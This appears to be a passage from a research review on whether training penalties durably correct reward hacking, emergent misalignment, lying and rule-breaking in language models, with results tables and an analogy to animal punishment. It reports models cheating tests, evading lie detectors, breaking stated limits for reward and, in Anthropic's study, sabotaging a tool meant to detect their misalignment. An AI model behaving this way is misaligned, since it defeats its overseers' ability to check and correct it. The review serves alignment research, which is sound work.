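With 128 examples per update, 2,000 examples make only about 16 updates. The effect of penalizing the model's own cheats with GRPO lasted about as long as the effect of training it on honest answers with SFT. Prefix-SFT did no better, which suggests that training on interrupted answers is not enough by itself to make the effect last longer.

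PEARL's effect lasted longer, but PEARL can also generate three times as many answers per question as GRPO, because it samples from up to three starting points. When He and colleagues doubled GRPO's group from four answers to eight, its exploit rate after the same 2,000 examples was "over 20%", compared with 36.3% for the smaller group. Much of PEARL's advantage on this task may therefore come from larger samples. The researchers compared the two methods with equal numbers of answers only on the second model.

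On Qwen3-4B, correction with SFT lasted longer than correction with PEARL. Both models cheated at a rate of about 7.5 percent after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He and colleagues suggest that SFT benefits from examples aimed directly at the cue. But the same examples gave SFT no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B, so this explanation is incomplete.

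### A model that became harmful after learning insecure code

The second model is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. This model has no trigger that a developer could target. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. According to Nature Asia's summary of their 2026 paper, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

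He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on the same 6,000 coding examples. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and those below 30 counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 1.5 to 29.5 percent. For instance, when a user mentioned being bored, the model suggested taking expired medications.

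The correction used 500 general questions on safety and ethics, with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. GRPO and PEARL used GPT-4o-mini's score as their reward. PEARL's interrupted answers were harmful answers to the same 500 questions, cut off within the first 40 tokens. The table shows the misalignment rate before and after retraining on insecure code. In these runs, GRPO and PEARL both started with SFT.

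| Method | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no correction | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Gradient ascent on the insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| GRPO after SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

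The first row gives the original model's rate after it was first trained on the insecure code. Every corrected model in the table ended with a lower rate, so the corrections did more than return the model to its starting point.

The SFT start matters a good deal. Without it, GRPO had a misalignment rate of 0.25 percent right after the correction and 3.2 percent after 18,000 insecure examples, about half its final rate with an SFT start. With 24 answers per question instead of 8, and still no SFT start, GRPO ended at 1.5 percent, slightly below PEARL's 1.7 percent in the table. PEARL ended at 0.12 percent under the same conditions. In this fairer comparison PEARL still did better, but the gap was 1.4 percentage points instead of 4.6.

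GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and judged the results, so a model could have learned to score well without behaving better. Three other judge models ranked the methods in the same order. After 18,000 examples, their rates were 0.1 to 0.5 percent for PEARL, 6.5 to 13.3 percent for GRPO, and 13.3 to 17.1 percent for SFT. On 48 questions not used in training, the rates were 2.0 percent for PEARL, 5.9 percent for GRPO, and 10.4 percent for SFT.

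The differences were much smaller on another model, Qwen3-8B. Retraining raised the misalignment rate of the uncorrected model to only 13 or 14 percent, and the rate of the model corrected with GRPO stayed at or below about 2 percent even after 30,000 insecure examples.

### How far the insecure-code results generalize

Emergent misalignment appears less consistently than these results suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. A model that acquires the behavior only under certain settings may also lose it more easily than one in which it is firmly established.

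Removing a behavior temporarily seems easy. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) corrected three smaller models with many kinds of good examples. Misalignment was low afterwards for most kinds, whether or not the examples resembled the original bad data. Methods are therefore easier to tell apart by whether the correction survives further training than by the misalignment rate right after it.

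But rapid changes in either direction can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely an effect of answer length. When the answers were equally long, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the corrective answers were advice of about 300 words and the retraining examples were programs, so length and format changed along with the content.

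A single misbehavior rate can also hide which kinds of misbehavior a model shows and which prompts trigger them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior in models trained on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could behave quite differently. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a corrected model can pass the usual questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the insecure-code examples.

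### Harmless training

He and colleagues also trained the corrected models on 6,000 worked solutions to unrelated mathematics and programming problems.

Further training of GPT-OSS-20B raised the exploit rate from 5.9 to 11.1 percent in the model corrected with SFT, from 6.6 to 12.4 percent in the one corrected with GRPO, and from 2.0 to 4.1 percent in the one corrected with PEARL. All three rates roughly doubled, so PEARL's lower final rate mostly reflects its lower starting point. None of the models returned to the original model's 26.1 percent.

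On Qwen3-4B, the exploit rate of the model that GRPO had failed to correct fell from 74.8 percent to 5.2 percent after the harmless training. That training evidently removed most of the cheating by itself, perhaps by getting the model into the habit of working problems out. The low final rates after SFT (4.5 percent) and PEARL (4.0 percent) are therefore weak evidence that those corrections lasted.

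The harmful behavior did not return either. After SFT, the misalignment rate fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent. For GRPO and PEARL, it stayed below 1 percent whether or not training began with SFT.

### Safety training that changes mainly the first words

PEARL builds on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argues that safety training is fragile because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Making the first token of a harmful answer very unlikely makes the whole answer very unlikely, even if the rest would almost certainly follow once the answer began. Anything that gets the model past the opening then brings the old behavior back.

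Qi and colleagues' simplest evidence comes from models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B complied with 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests. When they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. A few opening words are enough to make a model without safety training look safe, and safety training can achieve the same effect by changing mainly those words. When they compared models with and without safety training on harmful answers, the token probabilities differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

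The reverse test gave a matching result. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat rarely complied with harmful requests, but when its answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases. With the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0 percent of cases.

Fine-tuning changed the opening tokens of responses most. In one run, training on 100 harmful examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six updates. When Qi and colleagues strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens during such training, compliance ended at 4.6 percent instead of 88.9. With a weak restriction on every token, it ended at 86.2 percent. The strong restriction protects a model only if whoever trains it next uses it.

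Ordinary training produces this pattern because it rarely includes answers that start badly and then recover. People don't write such examples, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal stops producing bad openings that reinforcement learning could penalize. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the later tokens of a refusal contribute less to training. When a model is trained to imitate a refusal, the push to raise each token's probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. After "I cannot", even a model not yet trained to refuse gives a high probability to the rest of the refusal.

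The proof assumes that p, the probability the model gives a later token, approaches 1. In the measured models, p rose sharply after the opening but leveled off at around 0.5. At that value, a later token still gets about half the push of a token the model didn't expect at all, so this can be only part of the explanation.

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the model's responses by adding 256 examples in which the model refuses after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests.

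| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| After training on summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After training on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| After training on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The recovery examples protected the model well against further training on harmless data but only partly against training on harmful examples. Some of the benefit may come from extra practice at refusing, which the comparison model didn't have. Prefix-SFT, which adapts this method, also gave limited protection against retraining on the bad behavior.

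Later work generally accepts the finding, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) designs a defense around it. But the pattern isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, log-probability fell by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 after ordinary training, so even ordinary training had some effect well past the opening.

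*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from a model's internal activity as the answer gets longer. The researchers read this signal by inserting, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A model can therefore carry information about the harm deep into an answer without acting on it, which may be why training on recoveries can work with so few examples.

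### Drift back toward earlier training

A different explanation is that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and prove that a small amount of new data worsens the compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the safety data, compression of the safety data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

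The theorem applies to a model trained on all the data together, but developers train in stages. It also assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

In the first experiment, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. The two directions used different answers, so the earlier answers might simply have been easier to predict.

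The second experiment comes closer to testing whether safety training lasts. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost that safety faster, before the decline leveled off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

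This result suggests that adding more corrections doesn't always make their effects last longer. But the later training directly opposed the earlier training, so the experiment can't fully separate a tendency to revert toward pretraining from ordinary learning of the new examples.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to models fine-tuned on insecure code. It argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, and that the harmful behavior is partly what this training had covered up.

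In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) challenge the idea that drift back is the whole explanation. In their experiments, models that had learned harmful behavior lost it within a few updates on harmless data, just as safe models quickly lost their safety on unsafe data. A recently learned behavior seems easy to reverse whether it is good or bad.

They also derive how the variety of the training answers affects this pull. In the simplest case, for the choice of a single token,

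pull = (share of bad answers × C_bad) − (share of good answers × C_good)

where a negative value pulls the model toward bad answers. C measures how concentrated each kind of answer is, and equals the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible tokens. Suppose 90 percent of answers are good, and the bad ones are spread evenly over ten tokens, so that C_bad is 0.1. If every good answer begins with the same token, C_good is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If the good answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the pull is only −0.08.

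The experiments support this prediction. Models that had learned to refuse from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when both started equally safe. This happened in further training on unsafe data and on ordinary instructions. The use of a fixed template may also help explain why Prefix-SFT, which adds the same corrective sentence every time, was not very durable.

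A model can retain effects of training that its behavior does not show. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on one behavior, reversed it, and then trained them on the first behavior again. They started this last stage from models that scored about the same as before any of the training. Models with more of the original training relearned the behavior faster, so reversing it had not removed every trace. Drift toward pretraining does not by itself explain this trace. The trace also makes corrections easier to undo, since models that had recovered from emergent misalignment became harmful again after a few updates on bad data. The theory covers only SFT with limited data, and Huang and colleagues could not measure the proposed forces directly in real models.

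The results of harmless training in the study by He and colleagues partly fit the idea that further training returns a model to an earlier state. On GPT-OSS-20B, cheating rose toward the original model's high rate, and misalignment after SFT fell toward its low rate. The Qwen3-4B results fit less well, because exploit rates ended far below the original 19.8 percent. Training on worked solutions probably had a direct effect on how that model answered questions.

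### Where the penalties fell

The results for PEARL support the idea that a correction lasts longer when it also covers answers that have already started to go wrong. They don't show whether a heavy penalty lasts longer than a light one, because the planted answer always received −1. In PEARL's version of the cheating task, every group contains only rewards of +1 and −1, so a penalty of 10 would produce the same advantages after group normalization.

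PEARL may also change how many penalties the model receives, because the model keeps failing when it continues interrupted bad answers, even after the answers it begins itself have become good. In one comparison, He and colleagues matched the number of answers but not the number of bad ones, so part of PEARL's durability could come from more penalties rather than from where they fell.

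## When only part of the misbehavior is penalized

He and colleagues could penalize every cheating answer because they had planted the cheating themselves. A developer who relies on a monitor misses some misbehavior and usually checks only some of the settings in which the model works. Training then penalizes only part of the misbehavior and may even reward the rest.

### A lie detector that misses some lies

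In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied the share of lies a detector caught. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples in which the model knows certain facts and a user asks about one of them. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each question comes with a truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts.

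Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5 percent of the data as their lie detector and used it to help score the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. The high score for undetected lies represents reviewers who prefer a pleasing answer and don't notice that it is false. A more careful reviewer checks every flagged answer, so a false alarm leads to an extra review but doesn't lower an honest answer's score. The design therefore separates the effect of missed lies from that of false alarms, which the coding experiments could not do.

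The scores determined how likely each answer was to be labeled the better one of its pair. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then learned from these labels through either DPO or GRPO. DPO used the stored pairs directly. In GRPO, the model wrote new answers, and a reward model trained on the same pairs scored them. The table shows three of the resulting models. The hit rate, or penalty frequency, is the share of lies that the detector caught.

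| Training | Detector's hit rate | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85 percent of the model's answers once the hit rate fell below about 70 percent. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the hit rate fell, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic hit rates.

The detector missed some kinds of lies more often than others, and under GRPO the model learned to tell mostly those kinds. Average rewards don't predict this result. The detector catches 57 percent of lies, so a typical lie from the dataset gets an average reward of 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29, much less than the 1 point for the truth. Lying at random would get a higher average reward than telling the truth only if the detector missed more than two-thirds of lies.

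The same arithmetic suggests how much a heavier penalty could help. If a detected lie costs P points, a particular lie pays whenever its own chance of detection is below

1 ÷ (2 + P)

That is one-third at the penalty of 1 used here and one-twelfth at a penalty of 10. A heavier penalty deters lies that the detector might catch, but has almost no effect on lies it reliably misses. Cundy and Gleave did not vary the penalty. The models they trained with GRPO nearly always got past the detector used in their training, so a larger penalty might have changed little.

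DPO probably did better because it gives the model less room for trial and error. GRPO reinforces any new lie that goes undetected, whereas DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per question. With DPO, the model's rate of lying roughly followed how often the lie was labeled as the better answer. This is an advantage of stored answers, despite the drawbacks described earlier.

### Staying close to an honest model

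The penalty for drifting from the original model mattered as much as the detector. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, weighting this penalty heavily brought lying close to zero. With a weight below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies, and the answers also became repetitive. The weight mattered much less with a detector that caught about 91 percent of lies, and it made no significant difference with DPO.

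A drift limit can preserve honesty only if the starting model is honest. Cundy and Gleave point out that Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, and that another starting point might give different results. They also doubt that developers of the most capable models can use such a strong limit, because training for reasoning uses weaker and weaker limits.

The good result at high hit rates also has a weakness. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn that they scored well. When they used a reward model trained on the exact scores, the trained model generally lied more at the same hit rate. A larger reward model might also learn from fewer examples, which would raise the hit rate needed for honesty. But Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

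They recommend a hit rate above 90 percent, stored answers, a strong drift limit and a separate monitor not used in training. In their data, increasing the hit rate from 68 to 91 percent also raised the false alarm rate from about 0.1 to 1 percent, a minor drawback when a person reviews the flagged answers.

### Safety training that fixed chat but not agent tasks

Even a monitor with a high hit rate doesn't help in settings where nobody uses it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking In Production RL* (2025), which is quoted in the commentary *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the environments Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it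 began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage research. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

They then gave it ordinary safety training, using chat-style prompts and human preferences as the reward. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the correction had fully worked.

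The researchers found three effective remedies: more varied safety training, preventing the model from cheating, and telling it during training that cheating was allowed. Filtering the cheating answers out of the training data did not help. Making the cheats fail half the time reduced the broader misalignment by about half.

The commentary argues that varied safety training works only on the kinds of tasks it includes. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives some evidence against such a strict limit. Shen trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with a stated rule that it could break to earn more reward, such as a cap on calls to an outside service. The model broke the cap in 27.1 percent of attempts before training, 75.0 percent after training without a penalty, and 8.3 percent after training with a 1-point penalty for every violation.

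Shen then tested the models on kinds of tasks they hadn't been trained on. In some, the requirements for releasing a piece of work changed midway. The model trained without a penalty finished 53.1 percent of these tasks without breaking a rule, and the penalized model finished 89.1 percent. When a permission was revoked and then partly restored, the gain was only 10.9 percentage points. Another pair of models trained only on tasks about publishing test reports, and then had to schedule work within a resource limit. The model trained without the penalty broke the limit for profit in 45.2 percent of attempts, and the penalized model did so in 27.4 percent.

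Penalties in some settings can improve behavior in others, but the size of the improvement varies widely. All of Shen's tasks stated their rules, which may have helped the models apply what they learned to other settings. The comparison models had also learned to break rules, so part of each gap may exist because the penalty prevented that learning rather than because it made models more cautious. Penalizing the model after it had learned to break rules removed only part of the misbehavior.

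Shen's results on dilution are less encouraging than Anthropic's. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model broke the cap on service calls for profit in 18.8 percent of attempts, compared with 81.3 percent after the same amount of training on only those tasks. But after 128 updates, the model trained on the mix broke the cap in 97.9 percent of attempts. The two studies measure different things, since Shen counts the rewarded behavior itself and Anthropic measures its spread to other behavior. Still, if rule-breaking keeps earning reward, keeping the share of such tasks low may only delay it.

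### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from misbehavior that goes unpunished. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the behavior, for example telling the model that its only goal is to pass the tests and that cheating is acceptable. The developer removes the instruction before the model is used. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that this reduced the learning of unwanted behavior in four settings without much loss of the abilities that training was meant to teach. They also found that instructions worked better when they brought out the behavior more strongly before training.

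Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's experiment, even though the model still learned to cheat. The rewards were the same with and without the instruction permitting cheating, so the difference must come from the context in which the model earned them. According to the researchers, a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, and permission breaks that link. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

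Jose and Stastny (2026) independently replicated the result in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, five times with each kind of prompt. Models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. They also became more misaligned on other tests, such as one in which an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on these tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also mention another replication, with different models, that found no measurable benefit.

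Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come from the change of prompt between training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) repeated seven earlier set-ups with supervised fine-tuning. Unrelated instructions, such as a chess-player persona, sometimes suppressed unwanted behavior too, because the model tied what it had learned to the exact prompt used in training. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways weakened this tie, but often brought back much of the unwanted behavior. However, a change of prompt can't explain the whole effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that inoculation worked better than placebo prompts. It lowered misalignment from about 7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present in the test.

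Inoculation is also a poor substitute for a penalty when the behavior itself is the problem. Oliver Habryka, quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, objects that a developer can't just declare cheating acceptable on crucial tasks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation on models that agree with users' false claims. Such a model has to reject the claim and give the right answer, which inoculation rarely taught it to do.

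### Misbehavior that appears only in some contexts

The model in Anthropic's experiment behaved well in chat and badly as an agent, a broad and fairly obvious division. Dubiński and colleagues found much narrower ones. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers, then asked it general questions. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3 percent were. The bad behavior was as broad as in a model trained on insecure code alone, but it depended on a cue in the prompt.

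Correcting the model afterward worked better than diluting the bad data. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41 percent of questions when given the coding prompt, which is about ten times the rate without the prompt but still very low.

Inoculation can itself create a cue that triggers misbehavior. In the insecure-code experiments of Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated models behaved well by default but became misaligned when told that they were evil or that they wrote insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even an instruction to be honest could bring out the misaligned behavior. In *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute this misbehavior partly to using one inoculation prompt for every training example,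 which can also weaken traits the developer wants to keep.

The leaks were smaller when the training resembled reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for false answers. When they repeated that instruction in the test, 21.6 percent of answers to other questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.1 percent of answers were misaligned after training on another model's answers and reasoning, compared with 18.4 percent after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned. These differences may be one reason inoculation worked well at Anthropic, where the model trained on its own reasoned answers. Nobody has run the same search for cues on a model inoculated during full reinforcement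 learning.

In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such cues, models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger still did so after several kinds of safety training. Dubiński and colleagues summarize later work showing that such triggers can also form by accident and can reuse parts of the network that already serve ordinary functions. The triggers' persistence varies a good deal, and some accidental ones, like the coding prompt after 10,000 good examples, retain very little of their effect.

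### A penalty for lying or for getting caught

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that incomplete coverage undermines nearly all rewards based on visible behavior. A penalty for lying applies only to detected lies, so it fits the rules "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" equally well. A model that follows either rule perfectly is never penalized, but the second rule also lets it collect any reward from undetected lies. Since no monitor catches everything, Byrnes expects training to favor the second rule over time.

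If that is right, a larger penalty can't determine which rule the model learns, because a model following either rule never incurs it. Byrnes thinks that planting temptations and penalizing the model when it gives in can't determine this either. A prisoner who has been caught and punished several times has learned which attempts fail, but still wants to escape and will leave if the guards disappear. Byrnes is claiming that a system would misbehave if it were sure of getting away with it, not that it will get the chance. The claim concerns future systems that plan far ahead, including language models if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

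The strongest reply is that training starts with a model that already has tendencies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains that several motives can produce the same well-rewarded behavior, and that which one a model ends up with depends partly on what it was like before. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Byrnes agrees that pretraining gives language models good behavior to begin with, but expects more reinforcement learning to wear it away.

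A calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a model is 99 times as inclined to be honest as to lie when a lie would go undetected, and each rewarded lie strengthens the inclination to lie, relative to honesty, by 10 percent. The two inclinations are equal after about 48 rewarded lies. If the model had started only 9 times as inclined to be honest, it would take about 23. Starting with the stronger inclination toward honesty roughly doubles the number of lies needed but doesn't change the outcome. If undetected lies never earn extra reward, however, or the model never tries one, the original inclination remains.

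Cundy and Gleave's results are consistent with this view. Their GRPO reward depended only on the text of the answer, and undetected lies earned more than the truth. When the detector caught few lies and the limit on drift from the original model was weak, the model learned to lie undetected, as Byrnes would predict. When the limit was strong, the model kept most of its original honesty under the same flawed reward. This shows the value of keeping a model close to a good starting point, but not that good dispositions protect themselves.

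Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the reply more directly. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written set of principles, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. Further reinforcement learning then penalized harmful answers to plainly worded requests but rewarded them when the request came in a particular style. Without the training on principles, harmful answers to requests in that style rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps, while answers to plain requests barely changed. With the training on principles, the rate was 60 percent after 60 steps, but by step 120 it was nearly as high as without that training. Rewarding answers that followed the principles on some of the other prompts limited the rate to 65 percent.

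The dispositions slowed the learning without stopping it, much as in the calculation. A model trained on all the principles except the one against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay didn't depend on having learned that value. In 92 percent of its harmful answers, the model trained on the principles reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the model without that training. Some of the good effects lasted, since lying on a separate honesty test hardly increased. The experiment was a severe test, however, because training rewarded the exception every time, whereas a monitor that misses a few cases rewards it only occasionally.

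Inoculation is the best evidence for the reply. The same cheating for the same reward produced either a broadly misaligned model or a mostly well-behaved one, depending on what the cheating meant in context. But Jose and Stastny found that developers can't easily set this meaning in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described cheating favorably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned (scoring 0.37 to 0.55) than models that were not trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated beliefs are therefore weak evidence of how it will generalize from later rewards.

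Anthropic's chat result doesn't clearly favor either side. A model that had learned not to get caught might behave well in chat and badly elsewhere, but so might a model that had learned separate habits for chat and agent work and didn't reason about detection. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that such motives can produce identical behavior in training and very different behavior later.

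A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that monitors don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the model can't exploit their mistakes systematically. The simulated monitors in the coding task made random errors, and the models learned no way around them, which supports the objection. If a model can't tell which lies will be caught, the two rules lead to nearly the same behavior, and a larger penalty again has some effect. Byrnes answers that a sufficiently capable system will learn to predict this.

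## Which findings on animal punishment carry over to model training

Byrnes compares a penalized model to a prisoner, as if the two learned from punishment in the same way. Psychologists have studied punishment in animals for over a century, and many of their experiments vary its strength or frequency. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, and then some or all presses also bring a brief electric shock. Shock strength corresponds to penalty size, and the share of presses that bring a shock to penalty frequency.

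A rat feels an electric shock, but a language model never receives its penalty as input. The training code subtracts the penalty from the reward, then uses the result to calculate an update to the model. Rats and models can therefore respond alike for different reasons, so an animal finding is a reliable guide to training only if its cause is also present in training.

### Stronger shocks

*The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) describes four effects of shock as its strength increases. The animal notices the weakest shocks but behaves as before. Stronger shocks suppress the behavior for a while, still stronger ones reduce it without a full recovery, and the strongest end it altogether. Solomon (1964) describes the same progression.

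Church's main example is an experiment by Karsh (1962), in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. They then made one run a day for 40 days, with both food and a shock at the end. Shocks of 75 volts had no clear effect, and shocks of 150 volts slowed the rats down. At 300 and 600 volts, the rats stopped running within a few trials.

Penalties for cheating produced a similar curve in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, partly because in both cases the punishment competes with a reward. Church cites evidence that rats resist punishment more when the food reward is larger, and a hack that earns more reward likewise needs a larger penalty to deter it. The resemblance ends once the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, because group normalization can then make a moderate penalty and an enormous one equally effective.

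The evidence on whether well-practiced habits resist punishment is mixed. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) reports that rats resisted punishment more if they had spent longer pressing a lever for occasional food, but Church cites two experiments in which extra practice made punishment more effective. For models, the arithmetic is consistent with Estes's result, since even a large step barely changes a behavior that a model chooses 99 percent of the time.

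Severe shocks can suppress a behavior after one or two uses. Church describes an experiment by Lichtenstein (1950) in which ten dogs received a two-second shock whenever they began to eat in a restraining stand. They stopped eating there after an average of 1.7 shocks and did not start again on three further days of 20 trials each. This is the closest animal case to a one-off penalty, but ordinary model training has no equivalent, because a penalized answer is usually one of hundreds in a batch and the Adam optimizer limits how far that answer can move any weight.

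The effect on the dogs may have lasted because a dog that doesn't eat never finds out that the shocks have stopped. On-policy training is partly similar, since a model that never cheats can't earn a reward for cheating, even after the developer removes the penalty. But models produce so many answers that cheating would have to be extremely rare for the penalty's effect to last in the same way. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the untrained model tried the loophole in only about one in 1,000 answers, yet every run without a monitor learned to hack. To go 400 steps of 256 answers each without trying the loophole, a model would need a rate well below one in 100,000.

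### Sudden and gradual increases

Animals tolerate a strong shock better if they have first received weaker shocks that gradually increased. In an experiment by Miller (1960), rats ran down an alley for food and eventually received a 335-volt shock as they picked it up. Rats that had received gradually increasing shocks over the previous 75 trials slowed down much less than rats that had received none. The earlier shocks gave no protection if they came in a different apparatus, although a similar experiment with mice found some protection in that case. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) attributes the weaker effect of a strong shock after gradual increases to habituation, meaning that the animal gets used to the shock.

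In *Effects of repeated exposure to escalating versus constant punishment intensity*, Fontes et al. (2022) let rats choose between two responses and punished one response with shocks. The rats shifted further toward the unpunished response when the shock was moderate and constant than when it started low and increased across sessions. This is weaker evidence about suddenness because the shocks also differed in strength at the start.

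Habituation to pain has no counterpart in training, where a penalty of 3 subtracts three points every time, but the Adam optimizer does adapt in a loosely similar way. If all gradients suddenly grow tenfold, its updates temporarily grow to a calculated maximum of five times their usual size. If the gradients instead grow tenfold at a steady rate over 10,000 updates, Adam's running averages nearly keep pace, and the same kind of calculation gives a maximum of about 1.2 times the usual size.

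The other component is a learned baseline, which cancels out expected penalties much as a rat gets used to a shock. But when the model gives an honest answer, that answer scores above the baseline by the full size of the penalty. The penalty therefore still favors alternatives, whereas a rat that is no longer bothered by a shock has little reason to change its behavior.

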